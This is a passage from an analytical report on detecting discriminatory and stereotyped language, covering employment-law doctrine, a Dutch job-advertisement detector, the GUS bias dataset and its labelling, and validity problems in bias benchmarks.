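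A recent case shows how judges sort such remarks. Elizabeth Warner, a 58-year-old postmaster in New Hampshire, applied in 2018 for a more senior post in the town of Somersworth. Her manager, Kathleen Hayes, interviewed her and chose a 53-year-old man. In the First Circuit's *Warner v. Steiner* (2025), the judges considered three of Hayes's remarks:

- Hayes questioned whether Warner "had the energy" for the job. The judges held that "energy" does not necessarily refer to age, so this remark did not save Warner's claim of age discrimination.
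- At a meeting in 2020, Hayes called a group of young male employees "smoking hot". She said this more than a year after the decision and in an unrelated setting, so it did not help Warner to show sex discrimination.
- Hayes told Warner in the interview that Somersworth had never had a female postmaster, and she "wondered how that would work". A jury could conclude that Hayes doubted a woman could do the job.

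The third remark, together with the other evidence, was just enough for a trial on sex discrimination. The judges accepted that Hayes might only have been warning Warner about other people's sexism. A detector trained to find offensive language would be more likely to flag "smoking hot" than the third remark.

Courts often call a remark "stray" if it is too weakly connected to the employer's decision. The term comes from Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Price Waterhouse*, from which lower courts developed a doctrine. Under that doctrine, according to the employment law firm Littler, a comment is irrelevant to the employer's motive if it was unrelated to the decision and came from someone who didn't make the decision. It therefore can't prevent summary judgment, where a judge decides the case without a trial.

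Stone, in *Taking in strays*, a critique from 2012, shows how quickly the doctrine spread. A search for federal Title VII cases that mention stray comments or remarks found none from before 1989, 6 from that year and 204 from 2010. Stone thinks O'Connor was drawing a narrow distinction and did not mean to create a doctrine. She makes several objections to it:

- "Stray" has too many meanings. Some judges use it for old remarks, and others for isolated remarks or remarks made in another context. A judge may dismiss a remark for only one of these reasons without considering the rest of the evidence.
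- An isolated remark may reveal a bias that the speaker normally hides.
- The doctrine conflicts with another one, the same-actor inference. Under that inference, courts tend to assume that a manager who hired someone was not biased against their group when he later fired them. They are assuming that attitudes last for years, but they may also dismiss a biased remark from a few weeks before a decision.

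California's Supreme Court rejected the stray remarks doctrine for state law in *Reid v. Google* (2010). According to the law firm Cooley, the judges objected that it would exclude whole categories of evidence even when relevant. They wanted trial courts to consider such remarks together with all the other evidence.

Employers can reasonably argue that a biased colleague may have had nothing to do with a decision. Chevron Phillips Chemical's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes the case of Ronnie Coleman, a plant operator who accused his supervisor of racist comments. The company says the supervisor helped assess only the first of four practical exams that Coleman failed before it dismissed him. If this is correct, the comments are weak evidence about the dismissal, however offensive they were.

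Federal courts still use the doctrine, but not always strictly. Pospis Law's *ADA Disability Discrimination Claim Dismissed* summarizes a New York case from March 2026 in which the court considered factors including who made the remark and when. In *Hollis v. Morgan State University*, by contrast, an appeals court revived a claim partly because of comments a department head had allegedly made two years earlier. According to Parker Poe (2025), the department head did not make the disputed decision.

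Stone's view seems right, because relevance is a matter of degree and a judge who decides it on one factor loses information. A dataset of workplace remarks should likewise record the speaker's role, the date and any related decision. A "stray" label would hide those details, and annotators could not apply it consistently because courts disagree on its meaning.

### The same sentence in five settings

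A detector could easily flag the fourth example sentence, "We want a young man for this job", but its legal significance depends on where it appears.

| Setting | Likely legal significance |
|---|---|
| A job advertisement in the United States | Unlawful in itself, unless an exception applies. Title VII covers "man", and the federal age law has a similar rule that covers "young". |
| A radio interview with the head of an Italian company | Probably direct discrimination, by the reasoning in *Feryn* and the NH case. |
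| An email from an American manager shortly before choosing a man | Strong evidence of motive if a rejected applicant sues. |
| A remark by an American colleague with no part in the decision | Weak evidence, which some courts would call stray. |
| A line in a novel | None. |

The stereotype label's advantage, by contrast, is that annotators could apply it in the same way in all five settings. To apply a label based on the rules about advertisements, they also need to know the type of document, the country and the speaker's role, but not the employer's motive, which Alexander's scheme would require them to know.

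### A Dutch detector for job advertisements

*Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models* (Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector built around a legal rule. The researchers worked with the Dutch labour inspectorate, the employment insurance agency and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They defined explicit discrimination as wording that refers directly to membership of a demographic group, based on the definition of direct discrimination in the Dutch Equal Treatment Act. They called everything else implicit and left it out.

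People who look for unlawful advertisements in the Netherlands have relied on a "forbidden list". A program flags every advertisement that contains a listed term such as "male", with exceptions for phrases such as "male or female". Someone then has to read each flagged advertisement, and many turn out to be false alarms. For example, an employer may not ask for a male prison guard but may explain that the guard will work with male prisoners.

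The researchers first tried lists of terms for several kinds of discrimination on 2.4 million Dutch advertisements from 2018. They read about 100 sentences for each term. "Without an accent" was discriminatory every time and "mother tongue" 72% of the time, but "woman" or "women" only 8% and "man" or "men" 4%. They focused the project on gender because the list performed so poorly on it.

Five experts from the inspectorate and the insurance agency then labelled almost 6,000 sentences that each contained a listed term. They marked each sentence as "highly suspected discrimination" or as not discriminatory, or gave it a question mark if they were unsure or would need more than 30 seconds to decide. The word "suspected" is well chosen, since only a court can decide whether an employer has discriminated. GUS would also benefit from a label name that reflects this kind of limit.

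All five experts judged the same 600 sentences, and only one expert judged each remaining sentence. Agreement on the shared sentences was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.557. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.565 to 0.611, which does not include 0.557, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Even specialists with a legal definition and a narrow task disagreed fairly often, although they agreed better on "yes" and "no" than on the question mark.

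In the final data, 28.8% of the 5,947 sentences were highly suspected discrimination. The share ranged from 10.9% for "boy" to 60.7% for "female". For "man" or "men" it was 25.6%, far above the 4% in the first check, and Vethman and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also used roughly equal numbers of sentences for most of the main terms, however common each term was, so the forbidden list could have a lower precision than 28.8% in real use.

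They compared seven models of three types:

- Three used a bag of words, which records the words and pairs of words in a sentence but otherwise ignores their order.
- Three used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The researchers averaged the numbers for each sentence.
- The seventh was a Dutch version of BERT, a language model that represents a word differently depending on the words around it.

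BERT did best, with an average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) of 83.3%. Random guessing would score about 29%. The bag-of-words models scored 72% to 77% and the word2vec models 57% to 65%. Averaging the word2vec vectors probably lost the information that matters, such as whether "male" describes the applicant or a prisoner.

At 80% recall, BERT's precision was 75%. If an inspector had 1,000 sentences from the forbidden list, of which 288 were suspect, she could read only the 307 or so that BERT flags. She would skip more than two thirds of the reading and find about 230 of the suspect sentences, but miss about 58.

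To test whether the models could recognize discrimination involving new terms, the researchers also removed all the sentences with one term from the training data and tested the model on those sentences. BERT's average precision was 93% for "female" but only 53% for "woman" or "women". A developer who adds a new term to the list should therefore expect uneven results until annotators have labelled some examples of it.

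Finally, they ran the models on sentences that contained none of the listed terms and read the 100 that each model ranked highest. They considered 37 of BERT's suggestions highly suspect, compared with 7 for the next best model. But 25 of the 37 were job titles ending in "man", such as *timmerman* (carpenter), which the researchers acknowledge many Dutch speakers regard as neutral. The result, like Hitti and colleagues' label for pronouns, depends on whether a masculine form refers only to men.

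BERT also learned some false clues. Many of its top suggestions contained the word "enthusiastic", probably because "enthusiastic boys" was on the list. BERT and one of the bag-of-words models also flagged sentences about jobs that mostly men or mostly women do, such as plumber and nurse.

### Why rare violations cause many false alarms

The 75% precision applies only to sentences that already contained a listed term. Most advertisements are lawful, and a detector that reads all of them has many more chances to make a mistake. Earlier Dutch studies cited by Vethman and colleagues found explicit age discrimination in at least 0.16% to 0.24% of advertisements.

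Suppose 0.2% of 100,000 advertisements are unlawful, and a detector finds 95% of those but also flags 1% of the lawful ones:

- There are 200 unlawful advertisements, and the detector flags 190 of them.
- There are 99,800 lawful advertisements, and the detector flags 998 of them.
- Its precision is 190 / (190 + 998), or about 16%.

About five out of six flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of the advertisements correctly. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are and on the false-alarm rate. The table varies both and keeps recall at 95%.

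| Unlawful share | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 190 | 998 | 16% |
| 0.6% | 1% | 570 | 994 | 36% |
| 2% | 1% | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 190 | 100 | 66% |

The higher shares are realistic in some places. A manual check of 4,598 Dutch advertisements suggested that the true share of age violations was about three times the lower bound, or around 0.6%. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) found explicit gender preferences in about 2% of advertisements from an Indian job portal. Developers should estimate the share for the country and the kind of discrimination they want to detect before they promise a given precision.

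A precision of 16% can be good enough for an inspector, who would read 1,188 advertisements instead of 100,000 and find almost all of the unlawful ones. It would be unacceptable for a website that deleted every flagged advertisement, because 998 of those deleted would be lawful. Running the forbidden list before a language model also helps, because the list filters out most lawful advertisements.

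### Newer research on job advertisements

Several recent projects use job advertisements for other purposes. *Who Gets the Callback?* had language models choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each of 332,044 Indian job advertisements. *JobArabi* (2026) is a collection of Arabic job announcements from social media, intended partly for bias audits because few people have studied fairness in Arabic recruitment.

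These projects provide more data, especially from outside Europe and North America, but they do not provide a score to compare with BERT's. Current language models use context much better than the 2022 detector, so they would probably make fewer mistakes about male prisoners. They would not resolve disputes over job titles, because annotators have to decide what counts as a violation in those cases.

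### "Strong", "caring" and other coded words

An employer can also discourage some applicants without naming a group. In a 2011 study, the psychologists Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay examined gendered wording in job advertisements. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarizes their finding as a division between masculine traits, such as competitiveness and dominance, and feminine ones, such as cooperation and supportiveness. Such wording may affect whether people feel they would belong in a job, and therefore whether they apply.

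Later evidence supports at least the first part of this account. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also describes the work of Damelang, Rückel and Stops (2024), who analysed about a million advertisements and found that the division in wording persists. A study of wording alone can't establish whether the words change who applies, so researchers have to vary the wording and compare the applicants.

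Most legal labels should not cover coded words, even if their effect is real. "Strong" describes a trait that people of either sex can have, and a removal company may need it. "Caring" is a sensible requirement for a nurse. Vethman and colleagues consider such wording generally legal, though they call some implicit forms a grey area that is hard to enforce. The Sixth Circuit took a similar approach to housing when it refused to treat every discouraging description as a preference. In *Feryn*, the European judges did rely on how a statement would discourage applicants, but the employer had openly refused to hire members of a particular group.

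Context can make a coded word stronger evidence. In *Warner*, the judges contrasted "energy" with a remark from an earlier case, in which a manager had talked about "rejuvenating" the workforce in connection with an employee's dismissal. They noted that a jury could treat that remark as direct evidence of age discrimination. An annotator could not reach that conclusion from the word "rejuvenating" alone, since it can also describe changes to a company's brand.

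Companies such as Textio sell software that flags gendered wording so that employers can attract a wider range of applicants. This is a reasonable use of a detector, but the label should be something like "gender-associated wording", separate from "stated preference". An employer could then revise the first kind to see whether more people apply, and have a lawyer review the second.

An advertisement with neutral wording can still reach an unbalanced audience. *Who Gets the Callback?* cites Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), who found that Facebook showed advertisements for careers in science and technology disproportionately to men, although the text was gender-neutral. To find this problem, an auditor would have to examine who saw the advertisements.

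## Annotating text and training a detector with the three labels

The Dutch detector was trained on real advertisements labelled by experts, while the GUS detector was trained on sentences that one language model generated and another labelled. Using language models this way is much cheaper and lets researchers choose which groups the sentences mention, but it makes the detector's scores harder to interpret.

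### How Mistral-7B wrote the sentences

Powers and colleagues generated the text with Mistral-7B, a small language model. They chose it because it lacks the guardrails that make many models refuse to write insults. Each prompt specified a domain, a type of statement, a target group and a sentiment, so a prompt might ask for negative stereotypes about old people. They also generated 1,294 "fair" statements by asking for sentiments such as "slightly negative yet fair".

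Of the 3,739 labelled texts, 54.7% are statements and the rest are questions. They contain 69,679 tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Ethical Spectacle Research says on the dataset's page that all the sentences are meant to be biased, and suggests adding fair ones before using the data on unbiased text. Users should therefore check whether their copy includes them.

Finding generalizations takes much less reading if the text is generated. Only about 6% of the sentences that Davani and colleagues collected from the web generalized about a group. Mistral-7B could produce generalizations when prompted, including about groups that people seldom write about.

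However, the data contains only the prejudices that Mistral-7B associates with each group, in the style it uses when told to be a biased writer. Real prejudice is often less direct. For example, Ann Hopkins could be turned down for partnership at Price Waterhouse without anyone writing "Women are unsuitable as partners." A detector trained on generated text may learn to recognize the style as well as the bias, and a test on more text from the same model can't separate the two. Powers and colleagues acknowledge this gap between synthetic and real text as a limitation.

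### Tagging "Women are gossips"

GPT-4o then proposed the labels. For each label, Powers and colleagues set up one agent, a separately instructed copy of the model. Each agent received the definition of its label and four correctly labelled examples, and returned one tag for every word. If the tags did not line up with the words, the software let the agent correct them.

The tags follow a common scheme called begin-inside-outside, or BIO. B marks the first word of a span, I marks any further words in it, and O marks words outside it. The first example sentence would look like this:

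| Word | Generalization | Unfairness | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | B | O | B |
| are | O | O | I |
| gossips | O | B | I |
| . | O | O | O |

The stereotype span covers all three words, and the two shorter spans lie inside it. The full stop stays outside because the codebook excludes trailing punctuation unless it affects the meaning.

The B tag is useful when two spans with the same label are next to each other. If an annotator marks "lazy" and "thieving" as separate insults in "lazy thieving teenagers", a B on "thieving" shows where the new span starts. Without the B tag, the two words would look like a single span.

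Many tagging systems allow only one tag per word, so an annotator would have to decide whether "gossips" is an insult or part of a stereotype, although it is both. The GUS detector uses seven tags, a B and an I for each of the three labels and an O for neutral words. It estimates a separate probability for each tag and accepts every tag that reaches 0.5, so "Women" can begin both a generalization and a stereotype.

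The detector is a version of BERT, the type of model that did best on the Dutch advertisements. BERT breaks some words into pieces, such as "gossips" into "gossip" and "s". The first piece then gets the B tag and the second gets the I tag.

### What human review adds

The October 2024 version of the paper presented agents as a way to avoid a "potentially subjective human annotation process". Ethical Spectacle Research likewise says GPT-4o labelled the data and does not mention human review. The September 2025 version of the paper describes five annotators with advanced training in computational linguistics and the social sciences. They practised for two hours on 20 texts and met weekly to discuss problems. Disagreements went through two rounds of review, and a senior adjudicator settled the difficult ones.

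It is unclear how much this review changed. Both versions of the dataset have the same number of texts, and the detector's F1 for each label is the same in both. If the annotators had corrected many tags and the researchers had then retrained the detector, some of the scores should have changed. The review may have taken place before the first version, or the annotators may have accepted almost everything GPT-4o proposed.

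Powers and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a tenth of the data, or about 374 texts. The F1 between the annotators' spans was 0.82, counting only exact matches. For individual tokens, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.78. These are high figures for such loose definitions. The Dutch experts reached a kappa of only 0.557 with a legal definition, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

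The annotators may have agreed because Mistral-7B's sentences are blatant and therefore easy to label, or because they were looking at the same proposals from GPT-4o. Two people who accept the same suggested label agree with each other whether or not the label is right.

People tend to accept such suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made most groups more confident. People adopted so many of them that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the language models' scores rose significantly.

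The crowdworkers were paying attention. They failed about 12% of the questions that checked their understanding, and the suggestions made no significant difference to this rate. They probably accepted the suggestions because they found them plausible, which is harder to prevent than carelessness. Trained annotators with a codebook may be more independent. But an annotator who would never have thought to mark "Women" as a generalization could easily leave the tag in place if GPT-4o had already put it there.

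The suggestions can also be biased. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models as annotators, including GPT-4o. The first experiment used short biographical texts that were identical except for a name. 18 of the 19 models were more likely to describe the person as gossipy when the name was associated with Black people. The difference averaged only about 2 percentage points and was statistically significant for just two models.

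Dialect had larger effects. Törnberg wrote the same messages in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen models were more likely to label the second version toxic, by about 9 percentage points on average. Toxicity is close to unfairness in GUS, so an agent might also label more words in that dialect as unfair. This probably matters less for Mistral-7B's sentences than for real social media posts, which someone might want to label with the same agents.

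A project that uses model-proposed labels should have annotators label part of the data, including the whole test set, before they see any proposals. Comparing these labels with the reviewed ones would show how much the proposals influenced the annotators. Running the agents on pairs of sentences that differ only in a name or dialect would also help. Törnberg warns that checking a small sample against human labels, the usual safeguard, is unlikely to reveal this kind of bias.

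### Why rare labels need focal loss

Most words in the data are neutral, and few are labelled unfair. During training, a program calculates a penalty, called the loss, for each of the detector's answers and adjusts the detector to reduce the total. The usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer. The penalty for a confident correct answer is small, but thousands of these penalties add up to a large total.

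Suppose the detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 in 1,000 easy cases and 0.30 in 10 hard ones. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.051 for each easy case and 1.20 for each hard one. The totals are 51 and 12, so about four fifths of the loss comes from cases the detector already gets right. Training then does more to raise the detector's confidence on neutral words than to improve its detection of insults.

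Focal loss, which computer vision researchers developed for finding objects in images, reduces the weight of the easy cases:

FL(p) = −α (1 − p)^γ log(p)

The factor (1 − p)^γ is close to 0 when the detector is confident and correct. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.05² = 0.0025 for the easy cases and 0.70² = 0.49 for the hard ones. Ignoring α, the total loss becomes about 0.13 for the easy cases and 5.9 for the 10 hard cases, which now account for 98% of the loss.

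The other setting, α, balances cases where a tag applies against cases where it doesn't. A higher α penalizes missed tags more heavily. Powers and colleagues tried several values of both settings and found that α mattered much more than γ. With γ fixed at 2, the F1 for unfairness was 0.01 at an α of 0.1, rose to 0.61 at 0.65 and fell to 0.54 at 0.8. When γ varied between 0.5 and 4, the average F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.80.

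With ordinary loss, the detector had an average precision of 0.93 but a recall of only 0.63. It rarely flagged a word wrongly, but it missed many it should have flagged. Focal loss lowered precision to 0.82 and raised recall to 0.77.

According to the September version, the researchers tested these settings on validation data, which is separate from the final test data. But the F1 scores for the best setting are identical to the main results for every class. If they chose the setting using the test data instead, the main results are probably a little too high.

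### The detector's scores

Powers and colleagues trained the detector on 70% of the texts, validated it on 15% and tested it on the remaining 15%, or about 560 texts. They combined the B and I tags for each label because they cared more about whether the detector identified the bias than whether it found the exact boundaries.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
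| Unfairness | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Stereotype | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neutral | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The average F1 of 0.80 includes neutral words, which are the easiest class. The average for the three bias labels alone is 0.75.

The figures for unfairness are inconsistent. A precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.49 give an F1 of (2 × 0.69 × 0.49) / (0.69 + 0.49), or about 0.57, not 0.61. This might be because the researchers scored the B and I tags separately and then averaged the results. Suppose the B tag had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30, and the I tag had 0.48 and 0.68. The averages would be 0.69 and 0.49, as in the table, but the F1 scores would be 0.45 and 0.56, which average 0.51.

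But if all three averages give the tags the same weights, the average F1 can never be higher than the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall, so averaging over tags cannot explain a figure above 0.57. Rounding is too small to close the gap. The researchers may have calculated F1 after combining the tags and precision and recall before combining them, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

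A recall of 0.49 means that the detector missed about half of the words labelled unfair. The label is difficult to detect because it is rare, its spans are often short, and whether a word is harsh is a matter of judgment. An employer who used the detector to look for insults in managers' messages would probably miss more than half of the insults, since real messages are less like the training data than the test sentences were.

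The high score for stereotypes may partly reflect how long the spans are. A stereotype often takes up a whole sentence in this data, so a detector could do well by marking every word of any sentence that sounds biased. A harder test would include sentences in which only a few words express the stereotype, such as the one about the uncle who books taxis.

### NBIAS and its single label

GUS was partly a response to an earlier system, *NBIAS* (Raza, Garg and colleagues, 2023), which uses only one label, "BIAS". *NBIAS* defines bias as any wording that could provoke "prejudiced comprehension" or induce stereotyping. It applies the label to hospital records, job advertisements and BABE, a collection of news and social media text in which experts had marked biased words.

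Annotators worked with a list of suspicious words for each kind of bias. The list includes "bossy" and "hysterical" under gender and "welfare queen" under social status, but also "elderly", "immigrant" and "foreigner". An annotator who followed it too closely would mark "The clinic treats elderly patients" as biased.

Raza and colleagues also used a model to propose labels, but they first trained it on human annotations. Annotators labelled 20% of the data by hand, and the researchers trained BERT on those labels. BERT then labelled the rest in batches, and experts checked the results. BERT therefore learned from human decisions, whereas GUS started with GPT-4o's interpretation of a short definition. However, BERT's labels can still sway the experts who check them. Two independent reviewers who assessed the finished labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which has the same weakness as the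 agreement in GUS.

The detector's F1 ranged from 0.87 on news and social media to 0.90 on job advertisements. These scores are higher than those of GUS, but the task is simpler. The researchers merged the B and I tags, so the detector only has to label each word as biased or not biased.

A single label is also easier to apply too broadly. To demonstrate the method, Raza and colleagues tag the sentence "The overpriced product from the highly successful company was surprisingly popular". Their table marks "overpriced", "highly successful" and "surprisingly popular" as biased, although the sentence mentions no social group, but they write in the accompanying text that only "overpriced" would be tagged. If the researchers give two answers for their own example, annotators will probably disagree about similar sentences.

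With three labels, users can at least see whether the detector flagged an insult or a claim about a group. A single BIAS tag on all three words of "Women are gossips" would not show which it was. NBIAS does have the advantage of using real text, and a company that only wants to choose job advertisements for a person to reread may not need three labels.

Powers and colleagues adapted NBIAS to their labels, trained it on the GUS dataset and reported that their own detector did better, with an average F1 of 0.80 against 0.68. But the adapted NBIAS has exactly the same average precision, recall and F1 as the GUS detector without focal loss. Both systems are based on BERT, so the comparison may be between two ways of training the same model. Powers and colleagues say that the adapted version also used focal loss, which makes the identical scores harder to explain. The comparison is therefore weak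 evidence that the GUS detector is better than NBIAS as originally designed.

### Two tests with news text

Powers and colleagues used BABE to test how much the generated sentences contributed. They had their agents label BABE's text with the three GUS labels, trained a detector on the labeled text and tested it on GUS. The average F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.05, with a precision of 0.02 and a recall of 0.22. They conclude that GUS covers bias more broadly than BABE, because BABE is smaller and limited to news.

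Some drop is expected, since only one of the two detectors had trained on sentences like those in the test. Training set size probably doesn't explain the drop. Raza and colleagues describe BABE as having 3,700 articles and tweets, about as many as GUS has texts, and list 18,700 samples in their own version.

An F1 of 0.05 is also suspiciously low. If it is an average over four classes, like the 0.80, the F1 for neutral words can't have been much above 0.20. If 60% of the words were neutral, a detector that called every word neutral would have an F1 of 0.75 on that class and 0 on the others, an average of about 0.19. The detector trained on BABE did much worse than that. A poor match between news and generated text could explain why it missed stereotypes about teenagers, but not why it failed to recognize neutral words. The training may have failed, or the tags may have been misaligned. Someone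 should repeat the experiment before anyone cites it as evidence against news data.

In the other test, the researchers ran the GUS detector on BABE. They calculated the proportion of biased words in each sentence, once from the experts' marks and once from the detector's. The correlation between the two was 0.42, so the detector's proportions account for roughly 18% of the variation in the experts'.

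This is some evidence that the detector responds to bias in real text, but it is weaker than it seems:

- The measure counts words without checking that they are the same words. The detector and the experts could each mark two words in a sentence and disagree about both.
- Dividing both counts by the same length can create a correlation. If the experts and the detector each marked exactly one word in every sentence, short sentences would have high values on both measures and long ones low values. The correlation would be perfect even if they never chose the same word.
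- The researchers grouped the sentences by the number of labels the detector found and used the lowest value in each group. They call this a conservative estimate, but it makes the result hard to apply to individual sentences.
- According to the October 2024 version, they used only sentences that the experts considered biased. The test therefore doesn't show whether the detector leaves unbiased news alone.

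A simpler test would compare the detector's marks with the experts' on real text. Recall would be the share of the experts' marked words that the detector also marks, and precision the share of the detector's marked words that the experts also marked. Even good results would not show whether either set of marks captures what "bias" ought to mean, which is a question of construct validity.

### Asking language models to mark spans

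Powers and colleagues also tested generative language models from around 2024 and found that BERT and similar models were faster and more accurate. But the comparison favours BERT, because it had trained on thousands of tags that GPT-4o proposed and was tested on more tags from the same source.

There was a practical problem too. BERT gives every word its own tags, but a chatbot writes a new text, and software has to match that text to the original. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared three ways of doing this:

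- **Tagging:** the model copies the whole text and puts markers around each span.
- **Indexing:** the model gives the position of the span's first and last characters.
- **Matching:** the model lists the words of each span, and software searches for them in the text.

Tagging was the most reliable method overall. Llama 3.3, which the GUS researchers had also tried, had an F1 of 0.83 with tagging, 0.82 with basic matching and only 0.28 with indexing when it looked for names of people, places and organizations. Indexing requires models to count characters, which they do badly. Models also tend to tidy up text as they copy it, for example by removing the spaces around a hyphen, and the software then can't find the span.

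The experiments assume that spans do not overlap, so they do not directly cover a sentence like "Women are gossips". Running the model once for each label, as GUS did with its agents, would handle such sentences as long as spans with the same label don't overlap.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) describes a newer method that almost eliminates copying errors by allowing the model to produce only the next piece of the original text or a valid marker. Only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed, while the same instructions without the constraint produced altered text about a third of the time. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so it doesn't work through an ordinary chat service.

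Choosing which words to label is still difficult. Štulc and Drchal tested models on marking the toxic words in social media posts, a task that resembles applying the unfairness label. Across all the models and methods they tried, F1 ranged from about 0.13 to 0.33, compared with as much as 0.87 for names in news text. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.61 in GUS, because the models had no training on the task and the posts were real. Štulc and Drchal tested only open models, so the strongest closed ones may do better.

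People also find the task hard. All of the posts had been judged toxic as a whole, but almost half contained no words that a majority of annotators had marked. A comment can be hostile without any single word making it so, and a label that must attach to particular words doesn't suit such comments.

Štulc and Drchal propose their method as an aid for human annotators. Compared with the other methods they tested, it missed the fewest correct spans but usually proposed more wrong ones. A reviewer would therefore spend more time deleting labels than adding them. Many of the wrong labels could remain after the review, because the crowdworkers readily accepted plausible suggestions.

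## Testing whether the labels measure what they are named for

Annotator agreement and a detector's F1 compare labels with other labels, not with the concept the labels are named for. Comparing a label with its concept is harder because nobody can observe a concept directly. Psychologists and education researchers have long had this problem when measuring intelligence and good teaching, and their methods also work for text.

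### Why high agreement and a high F1 are not enough

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains these methods to computer scientists. One of its examples is software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Many versions predict what each patient will cost, assuming that the most expensive patients need the most care. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with similar needs. In one version, only 18% of the patients chosen were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because cost was a poor measure of need.

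Annotators can apply a label consistently even if it doesn't measure what it is named for. If they marked every sentence about women as a stereotype, they would agree perfectly and a detector could easily learn the rule, but they would also mark sentences that contain no stereotype, such as "Two women live next door."

The missing quality is construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds, which the table applies to a label for stereotypes.

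| Kind of validity | Question about the label | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labelled sentences look like stereotypes? | The detector flags "My dog is cute." |
| Content | Does the label cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Annotators miss beliefs about how women ought to behave. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other well-tested measures of stereotypes? | Two stereotype detectors flag different sentences. |
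| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | The flags mostly follow swear words. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | People from the group find flagged and unflagged texts equally stereotyped. |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what researchers already know? | Job advertisements from 1960 get no more flags than current ones. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A forum deletes complaints about sexism. |

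Validity is a matter of degree, so passing one check doesn't establish that a measure is valid. Agreement with another measure is especially easy to overrate, because both may rest on the same faulty assumption. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Scores that all treat arrests as evidence of crime will probably agree with each other, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same kinds of validity to examine language models that act as judges, which can also share assumptions. If a second language model agreed with the labels GPT-4o proposed for GUS, the reason might be that both models had learned the same associations.

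Jacobs and Wallach want researchers who measure a contested concept such as fairness to say which meaning they are using, but do not insist that everyone agree on one. Nobody can test whether an "unfairness" label is valid until its creators specify that meaning.

### What 146 papers meant by "bias"

Researchers often leave unclear whether their labels measure what they are named for. *Language (Technology) is Power*, by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP systems available before May 2020 and recorded which harms each paper gave as its motivation and which harms its technique addressed. A paper could count in several categories.

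| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with this technique |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

The mismatch between label and measurement is largest for allocational harm. A paper typically warns that stereotypes in a language system might affect how software filters résumés, then measures only the stereotypes. The warning may be right, but the measurement is not evidence for it. Someone who labels sentences "unfair" because employers discriminate makes a similar unsupported inference.

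The survey also found that some papers used "racial bias" to mean that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words, while others used it to mean that a system rated posts in African American English as more offensive. The first problem is that a group is depicted badly and the second is that writers are treated badly, so a technique that corrects one may do nothing about the other.

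Blodgett and colleagues recommend using research from outside NLP, stating what is harmful and to whom, and working with the communities affected. The early versions of the GUS paper show that citing outside research is not enough and that the definitions have to use it as well. Their survey left out papers that use NLP to measure bias in text, so its figures do not measure how common these problems are among datasets like GUS.

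### Flaws in four benchmarks for stereotypes

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined individual test items in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. StereoSet measures whether a language model rates stereotyped words or sentences as more likely than alternatives. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a program links pronouns to the right person, for example whether it links "he" to the worker by default rather than to the nurse.

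The title of "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" comes from a StereoSet item that begins "I really like Norweigan salmon." The model then chooses between a sentence about an exchange student who starred in art shows and drama performances and one about an exchange student who starred on the football team. The dataset lists this as a test of racial stereotypes, but Norwegian is a nationality, salmon are not a social group, and the sentences about the student are unrelated to the opening sentence.

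Four of the researchers drew up a list of problems and checked samples of about 100 tests, or all 120 in Winogender's case.

| Benchmark | Tests in total | No problem | No problem, or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, where the answer needs world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
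| WinoBias, where grammar is enough | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include spelling mistakes and pairs that change two things at once. Correcting them would help little, because most of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs tests have deeper problems. An editor who went through the same samples counted each type:

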